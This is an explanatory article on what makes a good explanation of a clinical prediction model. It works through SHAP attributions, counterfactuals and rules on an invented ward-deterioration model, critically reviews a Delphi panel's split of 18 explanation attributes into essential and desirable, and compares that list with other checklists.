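# What makes a good explanation of a clinical machine-learning model: essential and desirable attributes

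## Clinical prediction models and the explanations attached to them

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition (a diagnostic model) or will later have some outcome (a prognostic model). Its inputs, which statisticians call predictors and machine-learning researchers call features, may include age, heart rate or a laboratory result. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of such models, describes their main use as supporting decisions, such as whether to order more tests or start a treatment. Well-known examples include the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures, but there are thousands more. Researchers published at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models in the first year of the pandemic.

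For a long time most of these models were regressions, which can be written as an equation that fits on a page. Machine learning, in which a program works out its own way of combining the features from past data, has changed that. Hospitals, for example, use scores to spot ward patients who are getting worse. Staff can work out the older Modified Early Warning Score by hand. Later scores came from logistic regression and needed a calculator or a spreadsheet. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a score built from gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The score uses 97 features to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC, roughly the chance that it ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, was 0.834, against 0.704 for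 the hand-calculated score. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it on the basis of these results. Unlike a regression equation, however, the model is too complex for anyone to read.

In this setting, an explanation is information for a user about how a model works or why it produced a particular output. Researchers have proposed many attributes of a good explanation. One is faithfulness, which means that the explanation accurately reflects how the model turns inputs into outputs. Another is plausibility, which means that users find the explanation convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful.

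### Who asks, and what they want to know

Developers, regulators, clinicians and patients want different things from an explanation. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar list typical questions for each group in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*. Developers want to know whether the features the model relies on make sense, mostly to catch a model that has learned an accidental pattern in its training data. Regulators ask that too, and may also ask whether an explicit equation could do the same job; the American Joint Committee on Cancer requires an equation. Clinicians want to understand the model's general logic, and then the reason for its output on a particular patient. Patients ask which of their own characteristics led to the prediction and what they could change.

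Even one person's needs change with how often they use a system. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) notes that an occasional user may want an explanation at every step, while a daily user may want one only when the output is surprising.

These requests differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behavior as a whole. The clinician above wants both, whereas the patient mainly wants a local one.

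The other distinction is between a model that people can read and a model that needs an explanation afterwards. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." A complex model can't serve as its own explanation, so developers have to add a post hoc one, which is in effect a second, simpler model that approximates the first and leaves things out. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that post hoc methods usually put human understanding ahead of completeness, so the explanation can hide the interactions and nonlinear relationships that justified using a complex model.

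However, people may be able to read a model without understanding it. PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices, is a case study in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025). It is a regression with a separate equation for each sex, twelve predictors and three interaction terms. Anyone can inspect the coefficients, but probably few patients or busy doctors could tell from them why one person's risk came out higher than another's. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) similarly says that AI experts consider a rule-based health model explainable, but that users without an advanced AI background are far from fully understanding its results.

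### One small model, three forms of explanation

An invented model makes the common forms of explanation easier to compare. Suppose a hospital watches its ward patients for deterioration using three yes-or-no features: whether the patient is breathing fast, whether blood lactate is high (lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, among other reasons), and whether the patient is on oxygen. The model is a logistic regression, so it adds up points on a scale called log-odds:

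log-odds of deterioration = −4 + 1 (if breathing is fast) + 2 (if lactate is high) + 1.5 (if on oxygen)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To get back to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A patient with all three features has log-odds of −4 + 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. The odds are then e^0.5, about 1.65 to 1, and the risk is 1.65 / 2.65, or 62%. The alarm sounds at a risk of 30%, or log-odds of about −0.85. Three yes-or-no features have only eight combinations, so the whole model fits in a table.

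| Fast breathing | High lactate | On oxygen | Log-odds | Risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −4 | 2% | no |
| yes | no | no | −3 | 5% | no |
| no | no | yes | −2.5 | 8% | no |
| no | yes | no | −2 | 12% | no |
| yes | no | yes | −1.5 | 18% | no |
| yes | yes | no | −1 | 27% | no |
| no | yes | yes | −0.5 | 38% | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | 62% | yes |

The features are realistic enough. In eCARTv5, the two most important variables were the highest breathing rate of the past day and the amount of oxygen delivered. *Exploring the impact of age on the predictive power* reports that NEWS2, a bedside score that sums points for vital signs, adds two points for any supplemental oxygen. The 30% alarm threshold is less realistic. In Churpek and colleagues' retrospective data, deterioration followed within a day only 9% of the time when eCARTv5 crossed its moderate-risk threshold,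 so a real ward alarm may well sound at a much lower risk.

Feature attribution is the most common form of explanation. It gives each feature a score for its contribution to an output. Here the scores come straight from the equation: for the patient with all three features, high lactate contributed 2, oxygen 1.5 and fast breathing 1, compared with a patient who has none of them. SHAP, the best-known attribution method and the subject of Lundberg and Lee's paper, uses a different comparison. It starts from the average prediction, and for a linear model with independent features the score of each feature is

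attribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

Say that a fifth of ward patients breathe fast, a tenth have high lactate and a fifth are on oxygen. The average log-odds are then −3.3, and our patient's attributions become 1.8 for lactate, 1.2 for oxygen and 0.8 for breathing, which together bring the total back up to 0.5. A patient who is not on oxygen gets −0.3 for that feature, a small credit for something absent. So the scores depend on the comparison, and two correct attributions for the same patient need not match. (On a real ward the features would not be independent either, since very sick patients tend to have several of them at once.)

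Contributions are harder to assign on the scale that people care about, which is risk. Oxygen raises the risk from 2% to 8% for a patient with no other feature, and from 27% to 62% for a patient who already has the other two. Its contribution therefore depends on whether one counts it first or last, so Lundberg and Lee average over every possible order. Starting from the patient with no features, this gives about 27 percentage points to lactate, 20 to oxygen and 13 to breathing, which together with the initial 2% add up to 62%.

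A counterfactual explanation describes what the model would have output had some inputs been different. The patient's predicted risk would have been 18% with normal lactate, 27% without oxygen and 38% with normal breathing. The alarm would still have sounded at 38%, but either of the other two changes alone would have silenced it, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them. Imrie and colleagues count this lack of uniqueness as both a strength and a weakness: several counterfactuals together reveal more about the model, but a user who sees only the one about lactate might wrongly conclude that oxygen made no difference.

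Rules are the third common form. In the table, the alarm sounds if lactate is high and the patient is on oxygen, and only then. This rule is exact and covers the whole model as well as the single patient. Extracting rules from bigger models loses some information. Imrie and colleagues cite a method of this kind that turned a model with 115 variables into rules that needed only three. Our rule loses information too, because it treats a patient at 38% and a patient at 62% alike.

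Fast breathing has a positive attribution, even though it does not appear in the alarm rule and never decides whether the alarm sounds for any of the eight patients. This is consistent because the attribution concerns the risk score, not the alarm. But a nurse who asked why the alarm went off and was told "partly because of the fast breathing" would misunderstand the alarm, even though the explanation was perfectly faithful to the risk score.

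### Explaining the model and explaining the illness

In the earlier oxygen counterfactual, the model's estimate would drop from 62% to 27% if the patient were not on oxygen. This is true of the model, but removing the oxygen on that basis could kill the patient. Doctors give oxygen to people who are struggling to breathe, so it is associated with deterioration in past records, and the model has learned to use it as a sign.

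An explanation can be model-causal, identifying which inputs cause the model's output, or world-causal, identifying what causes the patient's condition or outcome. All three forms above, as they stand, are model-causal. Lactate can mislead in a similar way. Churpek and colleagues note that staff in real hospitals tend to order the test only for patients who are already deteriorating, so the order itself is a clue to the patient's condition, even before the result is known.

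Carriero and colleagues built a simulation to show how far a variable's importance to a prediction can differ from its causal effect. In the simulation, diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, without data on who had diabetes. The model predicted kidney disease well, with an AUROC of 0.80 on 100,000 new cases and well-calibrated risks (for example, about a fifth of patients given a risk of 20% had the disease). According to its SHAP values, insulin was the strongest predictor. Older patients had lower predicted risk, even though age raises the risk in the simulated world. This happened because the data covered only people in hospital, and older people are often there for other reasons. Both findings describe the data correctly, but neither would help a doctor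 decide what to do, and stopping the insulin would probably make patients worse.

Carriero and colleagues stress that this limitation also applies to models that are transparent by design, because the coefficients of an ordinary regression also record associations. SHAP is therefore not the cause. Our deterioration model is fully readable, but it doesn't help a clinician decide whether to remove the oxygen.

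Many users who ask about a prediction are really asking about the illness. Imrie and colleagues phrase the patient's question as "What can I change to alter the prediction?", but presumably patients care about staying well, not about the prediction for its own sake. An explanation that answers the literal question may still mislead them.

### Where the lists of attributes came from

The demand for explanations in medicine is older than machine learning. Doctors already wanted to know why expert systems, the earlier programs of hand-written rules, proposed a given diagnosis. People, mostly philosophers, have asked what an explanation should look like for even longer. David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The information has to be partial, because a complete history would never end. Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that it helps to ask why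 one thing happened rather than another, because then one needs to know only what differs between the two cases. *Explainable AI* (2017), a short paper by Tim Miller and colleagues, brought Lipton's point to AI researchers.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) did more than any other work to turn this literature into a list of requirements. It reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew out four findings. First, people's explanations are contrastive, meaning they answer why one thing happened rather than another, called the foil. Second, they are selective, because people pick one or two causes from a great many, and their choices are biased. Third, they are social, because they transfer knowledge in a conversation and depend on what the explainer thinks the listener believes. Fourth, citing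 probabilities works less well than citing causes. This last finding is awkward for clinical prediction, where the thing to explain is itself a probability and the model represents only statistical relationships.

These findings describe how people explain things to one another. Miller argues that they also matter for software because people will bring the same expectations to machines as they bring to each other. He adds that AI researchers had been relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although those who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. This is a decent reason to start from the findings, but a weaker reason to treat every one of them as a virtue. For example, people select causes in a biased way, and a hospital might prefer explanations without that bias. Miller's review also concentrated on everyday explanation, not on clinicians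 at work. It still had a large influence, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits its point about contrast with inspiring many researchers to work on counterfactual methods.

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers described an imaginary tool and a situation in which the clinician disagreed with it. In the intensive care version, an alarm warns that a patient is about to have a cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected.

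The clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study wanted to know which features drove a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and, in intensive care, which change in the patient had triggered the prediction. They saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They liked seeing similar past patients when working out a diagnosis, but not when time was short. The researchers then proposed three tests for an explanation: whether it suits the task, whether it can inform what the clinician does next, and whether it stays consistent. Under the second test, they judged counterfactuals unhelpful in intensive care when there is very little time to act. This contrasts with the enthusiasm for counterfactuals that followed Miller's review.

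The interviews covered only ten people, most of whom already knew something about clinical machine learning. No tool had yet reached their wards, so they were guessing what they would want, which may differ from what would help them in practice. Still, the interviews and the review supplied much of what later lists contain. For example, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, asked a panel of experts to rate attributes of explanations in a Delphi study, a survey conducted in rounds. The study's definition of an "interactive" explanation repeated Miller's account of social explanation almost word for word.

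## How an expert panel separated essential from desirable attributes

Researchers have based most lists of what makes a good explanation on one another's papers or their own experience. Kyrimi and colleagues found few lists that drew on experiments with users, and noted that researchers rarely involve the people affected. So they asked a panel of clinicians, AI developers and people who study explanation what an explanation of a health AI system is and which attributes make one good.

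### From 1,052 papers to 18 attributes

Kyrimi and colleagues first searched PubMed, Scopus and several other databases for papers on explainable AI that also used a word like "definition", "criteria" or "attribute". They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, published from 2018 on because the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) took effect that year. The search found 1,052 papers. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit, they reviewed 61, about half of which offered a definition or a list of attributes. They excluded philosophical work that doesn't deal with AI and studies of how people justify their own decisions, so the philosophy and psychology that Miller had collected could influence the questionnaire only through AI papers that drew on it.

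The researchers drew 21 candidate attributes from this reading. They then invited 135 people to take part, and 39 (29%) did. Of these, 25 took part in the first round and 32 in the second, but only 18 in both. The researchers sorted them into three groups: end users (clinicians and other health professionals), developers (including engineers, data scientists and statisticians) and theorists (including psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars). There were about as many end users as developers, and fewer theorists. Most participants had worked on explainable AI for two to six years, so the clinicians among them were probably not typical of those who encounter a prediction model on a ward.

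Participants scored each attribute from 1 to 7, and a score of 5 or higher counted as important. An attribute went through to the second round if more than 70% of participants scored it 5 or higher. Seventeen of the 21 did, and the participants proposed one more, which made 18. In the second round, the researchers classed an attribute as "important and critical" (essential) if at least 80% of participants scored it 5 or higher, and as "desirable but not essential" if at least 60% but less than 80% did. Anything lower would have been "not important", but all 18 attributes reached 60%.

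In a standard Delphi study, the same people answer in every round and reconsider their answers after seeing how the group responded in the previous one. In this study, 14 of the 32 people in the second round had not answered the first, so they had no earlier answers to reconsider.

### What the panel took an explanation to be

The panel had more trouble with the definition of an explanation than with its attributes. In the first round, Kyrimi and colleagues split published definitions into three parts (what kind of thing an explanation is, what explaining aims at, and what purpose it serves) and asked participants how much they agreed with each fragment. Many found this almost incomprehensible. They objected that no single definition could work, because an explanation depends on who needs it and why.

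For the second round, the researchers defined an explanation much more loosely, as an output that helps a user achieve a purpose. Agreement improved, with 69% giving the definition a 5 or a 6, but participants called it vague. One pointed out that it didn't distinguish an explanation from a prediction, which is a fair complaint, since a predicted risk of 62% is also an output that helps a doctor achieve a purpose.

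The researchers used those comments to write the final definition after the second round had closed, so the panel did not vote on its wording. It defines an explanation as a tool that gives a user insights into how a model built for a specific purpose works and into the reason for a particular output.

Some of the definitions are debatable. They define "a tool" as an additional component or extension of the model. SHAP scores fit that definition, but the deterioration model from the previous section would have no explanation until somebody added one, even though anyone can read its eight rows. They define "a user" as the person operating the model. This leaves out the patient, who is the subject of the prediction and usually doesn't operate the model, even though one of their examples is an explanation given to a patient about treatment.

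### The ratings

The table lists the 18 attributes with shortened definitions. The head counts assume that all 32 second-round participants rated every attribute.

| Attribute | What a good explanation does | Scored 5 to 7 | People of 32 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose aware | Suits the purpose it serves, such as improving a model or informing a patient | 97% | 31 | essential |
| Comprehensible | Is clear to its users | 94% | 30 | essential |
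| Informative | Gives what is necessary and sufficient to close the user's knowledge gap | 94% | 30 | essential |
| User aware | Suits the user's needs and abilities | 91% | 29 | essential |
| Domain aware | Uses the terms of the field | 91% | 29 | essential |
| Communicates uncertainty | Tells the user how certain the prediction is | 91% | 29 | essential |
| Context aware | Bears on the decision to be made | 88% | 28 | essential |
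| Faithful | Accurately matches how the system maps inputs to outputs | 84% | 27 | essential |
| Objective | Leaves the user as little room as possible for subjective interpretation | 81% | 26 | essential |
| Selected | Is specific and leaves out part of the complete cause of an event | 75% or 78% | 24 or 25 | desirable |
| Robust | Withstands small input changes that leave the output as it was | 75% | 24 | desirable |
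| Interactive | Transfers knowledge in a conversation and adapts to the user | 75% | 24 | desirable |
| Causal | Provides relevant causal information | 72% | 23 | desirable |
| Transparent | Helps the user follow the system's logic and perhaps notice that it is wrong | 72% | 23 | desirable |
| Contrastive | Answers "why x and not y?" | 72% | 23 | desirable |
| Evaluative | Presents evidence for or against the user's judgment and explains trade-offs between options | 66% | 21 | desirable |
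| Time aware | Suits the time the user has | 66% | 21 | desirable |
| Counterfactual | Answers "what would happen if?" | 66% | 21 | desirable |

The figure for "selected" is an inference. The attribute comes first in a list in descending order, above two attributes at 75%, and is below the 80% line, so its figure must be 24 or 25 of the 32 raters.

Most of the nine essential attributes are goals that few experts would oppose. Four of them (purpose aware, user aware, domain aware and context aware) require the explanation to fit the situation. The desirable group contains most of the kinds of explanation that a developer could choose to build, such as a contrastive or counterfactual one.

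The essential and desirable attributes are therefore not really competing, because an explanation sometimes needs a desirable attribute in order to have an essential one. For example, a doctor wondering whether to take a ward patient off oxygen needs to know what the oxygen does to the patient. Causal information is only a desirable attribute, but without it this explanation would leave the gap in the doctor's knowledge open and so would not be informative, which is an essential attribute.

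Nine of the 32 experts scored "transparent" 4 or lower. This is odd, because "transparent" means helping the user to understand the system's logic, and the final definition of an explanation includes nearly the same thing, giving insight into how the model works. Perhaps these experts were thinking of a clinician who wants the reason for one alarm and doesn't need to understand the whole system.

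### Two cases put to the panel

In the second round, Kyrimi and colleagues added a more concrete task than rating attributes in the abstract. Participants saw two medical case studies, each with two explanations that differed in complexity and content. They picked the explanation they preferred and then chose their reasons from the list of attributes they had just rated. In the first case 88% chose Explanation B, and in the second 72% did (28 and 23 people, if everyone answered). The researchers described Explanation B as more comprehensible and informative.

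The reasons participants gave matched their ratings. They valued information, clarity and an indication of the model's confidence. This is weak confirmation, because people who have just scored a list of attributes will tend to find the same attributes in whatever they see next. The explanations also differed in more than one respect, so it is hard to know which difference led people to prefer B. Their preference is also no evidence that B would have led anyone to a better decision.

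I would put more weight on what participants found missing, if only because nobody had suggested it to them.

Participants often asked for more interaction. They wanted to be able to request further detail or ask specific questions about interventions and counterfactuals. In the abstract ratings, "interactive" had scored only 75%, and "counterfactual" had tied for last place. Participants also asked for three things that were not on the list: a more visual presentation, suggestions of possible actions, and details of the training data and the population the model was meant for. People may find it hard to judge how much they need something until they see an explanation that lacks it.

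### Why six attributes fell short

Kyrimi and colleagues used participants' comments to explain the lower ratings. "Interactive", "selected" and "time aware" were classed as desirable rather than essential because their importance depends on the context and the user, so they might be critical in some circumstances but not in all. The importance of "causal", "contrastive" and "counterfactual" depends on the purpose as well as the context and the user. Participants added that these three types of explanation are not always feasible, especially when the model itself is not causal. AI developers made this point consistently, particularly about causal explanations.

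The first reason doesn't fully separate the two groups, because what counts as comprehensible also depends on the user. A cardiologist and a patient will need different wording, but the definition of "comprehensible" covers both, since it only requires that an explanation be clear to its users. "Contrastive" refers to one form of answer, so a participant who could think of a situation where that form was unnecessary had a reason to rate the attribute lower. The ranking therefore depends partly on how broadly each attribute was worded.

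Feasibility is a different kind of reason because it concerns what developers can deliver, while the question was what a good explanation should be like. A cheap and accurate blood test is desirable even if no one has invented it. The researchers concluded from the feasibility comments that causality should count as critical whenever it can be achieved, a claim that needs separate examination.

It is also unclear how participants understood "relevant causal information". The phrase could mean information about which inputs produced the model's output or about what is making the patient ill. The developers' objection makes sense only on the second reading, because one can find out which inputs drive any model's output by changing them and running the model again. Others on the panel may have read the phrase differently.

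There is less evidence on the remaining desirable attributes. One participant, commenting on "evaluative" explanations, distinguished models that inform, for example by predicting a risk, from models that give advice. Models that inform are much simpler to explain and leave the judgment to the user. A model that gives advice can't cover every scenario, so its advice may often conflict with the judgment of a user who has good reasons outside the model's scope.

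### How firm the 80% line is

The head counts in the table are inferred from the percentages, and the inference is fairly safe. If the same number of people rated every attribute, that number must have been 32. With 28 or fewer raters, no head count gives 97% after rounding. With 29 or 30, none gives 94%, and with 31, none gives 91%.

On these counts, an attribute needed scores above 4 from at least 26 people (81%) to be essential, because 25 people (78%) fell short of the 80% threshold. "Objective" had exactly 26, so it would have been only desirable if one of them had scored it 4 or below. "Causal" had 23 and needed three more. Nine people scored it 4 or below, and if three of them did so only because they thought it infeasible, then feasibility alone kept it out of the essential group. Each of the three attributes with 21 people would have been "not important" if two of those people had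 scored it 4 or below.

A different panel of the same size would have given somewhat different numbers. One standard way to estimate how different is the 95% Wilson interval. For a proportion p among n raters, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for "objective", with 26 of 32, is about 65% to 91%, and the interval for "causal", with 23 of 32, is about 55% to 84%. These intervals mostly overlap, and both contain the 80% line. The top and bottom of the ranking are easier to tell apart, because the interval for "purpose aware" is 84% to 99%, while the interval for each of the three attributes in last place is 48% to 80%.

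Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, because the same people rated both attributes. A sharper test takes the people who scored one attribute high and the other low, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Three more people scored "objective" high than scored "causal" high. The most uneven split this allows is three to nil, and three coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. So even that split would not show that experts of this kind care more about objectivity than about causality. Eight more people scored "purpose aware" high than scored "causal" high. Only one person scored "purpose aware" low, so the split was either eight to nil or nine to one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven at most about 2% of the time.

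A Delphi panel is meant to find out what a chosen group agrees on, with 80% as a conventional threshold for agreement, so it is reasonable that its members were not a random sample. But this means the result describes the views of 32 particular people, which makes it less useful to a developer who wants to know what experts in general consider essential.

At least two attributes lost support between the first and second rounds. Seventeen of the 18 had cleared a 70% threshold in the first round, but three of the 18 finished the second on 66%, which would have excluded them under the first round's rule. At most one of those three can have been the new attribute. Either people changed their minds or the 14 newcomers saw things differently.

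The measure would have a problem even with a much larger panel, because it counts how many people think an attribute matters, not how much they think it matters. If every expert gives an attribute a 5, just above the middle of the scale, it scores 100% and is essential. If 70% give another attribute a 7 and the rest give it a 4, it averages 6.1 but scores 70% and is only desirable. An attribute that is vital in some settings and irrelevant in others could easily produce the second pattern, and according to the participants' comments, several of the desirable attributes vary in this way.

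### Who was on the panel and who was not

Kyrimi and colleagues invited 17 regulators, but none replied, and they did not plan to include patients. They acknowledge both gaps and recommend that future Delphi studies include regulators and patients, whose needs may well differ from those of the people who answered.

The panel was also too small to compare its three professional groups. That comparison would have been useful because the complaint about feasibility came mostly from developers. If clinicians rated causal explanations highly and developers rated them low, there would be a disagreement, not visible in the overall 72%, between the people who want such explanations and the people who would have to build them. The feasibility comments would matter less if both groups gave similar ratings.

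The study team invited researchers whose papers they had found in their search, so some participants may have rated attributes they had proposed themselves. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 39 authors for the journal version of the study, including 33 members of an expert group. Among them are Tim Miller, whose review did much to popularize contrastive and selected explanations, and Shalmali Joshi, a co-author of the Toronto interviews. If this affected the contrastive attribute's rating, it probably raised it, yet the rating reached only 72%.

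The researchers had an interest in causal explanations. The study is part of a five-year fellowship led by Kyrimi that also develops causal explanation algorithms, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Explainable AI to ensure trust in clinical Decision Support Systems*. The ratings show little sign of this interest, since "causal" missed the cutoff. It is more relevant to how the researchers later interpreted the ratings.

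### How other lists compare

*The Right to Explanation in AI* describes a much shorter list of four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An explanation should give the reasoning behind a decision, be understandable to its recipient, accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, and make clear the limits of the system's knowledge (for example, that an image was too blurry for a confident answer). The last three correspond roughly to "comprehensible", "faithful" and "communicates uncertainty", which the panel also considered essential. None of the four requires an explanation to be causal, contrastive, counterfactual or interactive. This gives some support to the upper half of the ranking, although any list meant for every sort of automated decision would probably stick to general requirements.

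CLIX-M, a 14-item checklist for people who develop, test or review explanations in clinical decision support, is a closer comparison. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) present it in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics*. They based it on a qualitative study and recent literature, and did not ask a panel to rank the items. They offer it as a provisional guide that a later Delphi panel could refine.

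The two lists overlap considerably. The first item of CLIX-M is the purpose of the explanation, which was also the panel's top attribute, and the second is relevance to the clinical domain. CLIX-M has no separate item for counterfactual explanations. Brankovic and colleagues think these are useful for "what-if" reasoning when there is time, but possibly impractical in intensive care, where they can overload a clinician who has to act quickly. This fits the panel's view that the value of counterfactual explanations depends on context, but it is not independent evidence, because the checklist relies on earlier literature for this point, and Tonekaboni and colleagues had already reached the same judgment.

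Under the ninth checklist item, developers should discuss whether their method can capture causal relationships and, if so, how they validated this. An explanation that can't capture them doesn't fail the checklist. For urgent decisions, Brankovic and colleagues accept faster methods that are not causal, provided that developers use them cautiously and report their limitations. In practice, this is close to treating causality as desirable rather than essential, while requiring developers to disclose when it is missing.

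The lists differ most visibly on actionability. CLIX-M includes it as a separate item, which clinicians rate on a four-point scale from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". The panel's list has no close equivalent, although participants asked for possible actions as soon as they saw concrete cases. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of length of stay. Patients who have been in hospital for a long time are generally at higher risk of deteriorating, but a clinician can't change how long they have already been there. They recommend that dashboards for end users display only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others at most as optional context.

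Following this advice can make an explanation more actionable but less faithful. If length of stay contributed much of a patient's risk score and the dashboard left it out, the contributions shown would no longer add up to the score, and a nurse might attribute the rise in risk to breathing or lactate.

CLIX-M also has an item for coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with clinical knowledge and expert reasoning. This is close to plausibility, which the panel's list does not include. If a deterioration model had learned to treat an order for a lactate test as a warning sign, whatever the result, a faithful explanation would reveal this. Clinicians might rate that explanation incoherent, because ordering a test doesn't make a patient ill. The low rating would be valuable for finding the model's fault, but if explanations had to score well on coherence, developers would have an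 incentive to hide the fault.

The panel's "communicates uncertainty" sounds similar to the confidence item in CLIX-M, but the first is about how certain the prediction is and the second is about how certain the explanation is. To measure the certainty of an explanation, Brankovic and colleagues suggest recomputing it on repeated samples of the data, or retraining the model several times from different starting points, and checking how much the ranking of features changes. A model could predict with high certainty that a patient will deteriorate while its explanation changes from one run to the next, and a clinician who saw only the certainty of the prediction would not know that the explanation was unstable.

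Neither list shows how an attribute's importance varies from one use to another. For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues ran one survey of experts on explainable AI and another of crowd workers, asking how important each criterion was for a particular use, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. They found that the priorities shifted with the use. Their surveys were not specific to medicine, but a clinical panel could use the same design to find out whether the nine experts who scored "causal" low thought it unimportant for every use or were thinking of a different task from the other 23.

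## The essential attributes: fitting the user and being true to the model

Six of the panel's nine essential attributes concern whether an explanation suits its use: purpose aware, user aware, domain aware, context aware, comprehensible and informative. The other three (faithful, communicates uncertainty and objective) concern whether the user gets an accurate idea of the model. A hospital can learn a lot about suitability by asking its staff, but staff who know the model only through its explanations can't tell whether those explanations are accurate.

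### Six attributes or one demand

Kyrimi and colleagues define an "informative" explanation as one that closes the user's knowledge gap, and this definition implies most of the other five attributes. Information that a nurse can't understand doesn't close the nurse's gap, so an informative explanation has to be comprehensible. The gap also depends on who the user is and what they are trying to do. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor and an engineer investigating false alarms need to learn different facts about the same model.

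In *Explanatory pragmatism*, a philosophical framework for explaining medical AI, an explanation is good to the extent that it lets its audience draw the inferences they need for the purpose at hand. Anyone who calls a system explainable therefore has to say to whom and for what. In the framework's example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he says he doesn't understand it, because understanding it now means being able to repair it.

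"Domain aware" fits least well among the six. It requires an explanation to use the terms of the field, which help a cardiologist but may baffle a patient. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, an endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses, while a patient needs to know, in everyday language, what the result means, how certain it is and how it may affect the available choices. Because the right terms depend on the user, "domain aware" is better read as advice for writing to professionals than as a requirement for every explanation.

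The separate labels are still useful in practice because explanations can be uninformative in different ways, and a developer would have to fix each kind of failure differently. Suppose the deterioration alarm sounds and a nurse reads that high lactate contributed 1.8 to the log-odds. The fact is right, but the units are wrong for a nurse. A message that the alarm threshold is 30% is clear but doesn't help anyone decide what to do for this patient. A doctor who has just read the lactate result learns nothing from being told that it is high.

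The panel's high ratings are less surprising given that its members could endorse any of these attributes without committing to a particular design. The attributes only imply a design once someone specifies a user and a purpose, so there is little to disagree about before then.

*Explanatory pragmatism* faces a harder version of this problem, because if any purpose will do, almost anything can count as a good explanation. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the only purpose of the explanation is to help relatives who believe in astrology tell a coherent story about the illness. An astrological account would then be a good explanation. *Explanatory pragmatism* accepts this conclusion but argues that people almost always want the story to be true as well, and that medical ethics requires doctors to give truthful information.

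This means that whether an explanation needs to be true depends on which purposes people choose. If a hospital mainly wants staff to follow a model's advice, a false but persuasive explanation could serve that purpose very well. One can object to the purpose on ethical grounds, as the framework suggests, but it seems safer to require faithfulness separately, as the panel did. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, a later version of the framework, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) say that the quality of an explanation depends on people's goals and contexts as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness.

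### A list of features that few clinicians could check

Users may ask for an explanation that does not help them. Cachexia, a potentially fatal loss of muscle and sometimes fat, can accompany lung cancer, and a European consortium is developing a deep-learning model to detect it early from PET/CT scans. In interviews between 2022 and 2024, 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany said what they would want from such a tool. Seven called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. The kind of explanation they requested most often was the features behind the decision.

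The interviewers then showed them SHAP scores for an imaginary patient, topped by the five most influential features, which were measurements of body parts such as muscles and the pancreas. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the features, but some knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the scores to judge whether the alert was valid. Only two said they could, and both worked in nuclear medicine, where specialists read such scans.

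The list used medical terms and gave the clinicians what they had asked for, but most of them couldn't use it to check the model. This mattered for patients too, because some clinicians wanted the explanation so they could tell patients why they needed treatment. The nuclear medicine specialists who could use the scores don't normally see those patients, and one of them expected other doctors to read only the conclusion of a scan report.

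The interviews covered one unfinished tool, and the clinicians judged their own ability without taking a test. The result also depends on what the explanation is for. One clinician wanted to check that a wrongly entered body weight had not caused an alert. An explanation that showed the values entered would be enough for that, even if the clinician did not know how much the size of the pancreas should matter.

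Clinicians might do better with an explanation closer to the way they reason. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a decision support system's output, which came in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, or a version with a clinical explanation. Each form was used for six cases, and the order of the forms varied. Clinicians accepted the system's advice more with the clinical explanation than with either alternative. Those who accepted it more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system more usable.

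This is good evidence that SHAP scores alone are not the most persuasive explanation for doctors. It is weaker evidence that the clinical explanation was better, because acceptance is only good when the advice is right. Sound medical reasons might raise acceptance of bad advice just as much.

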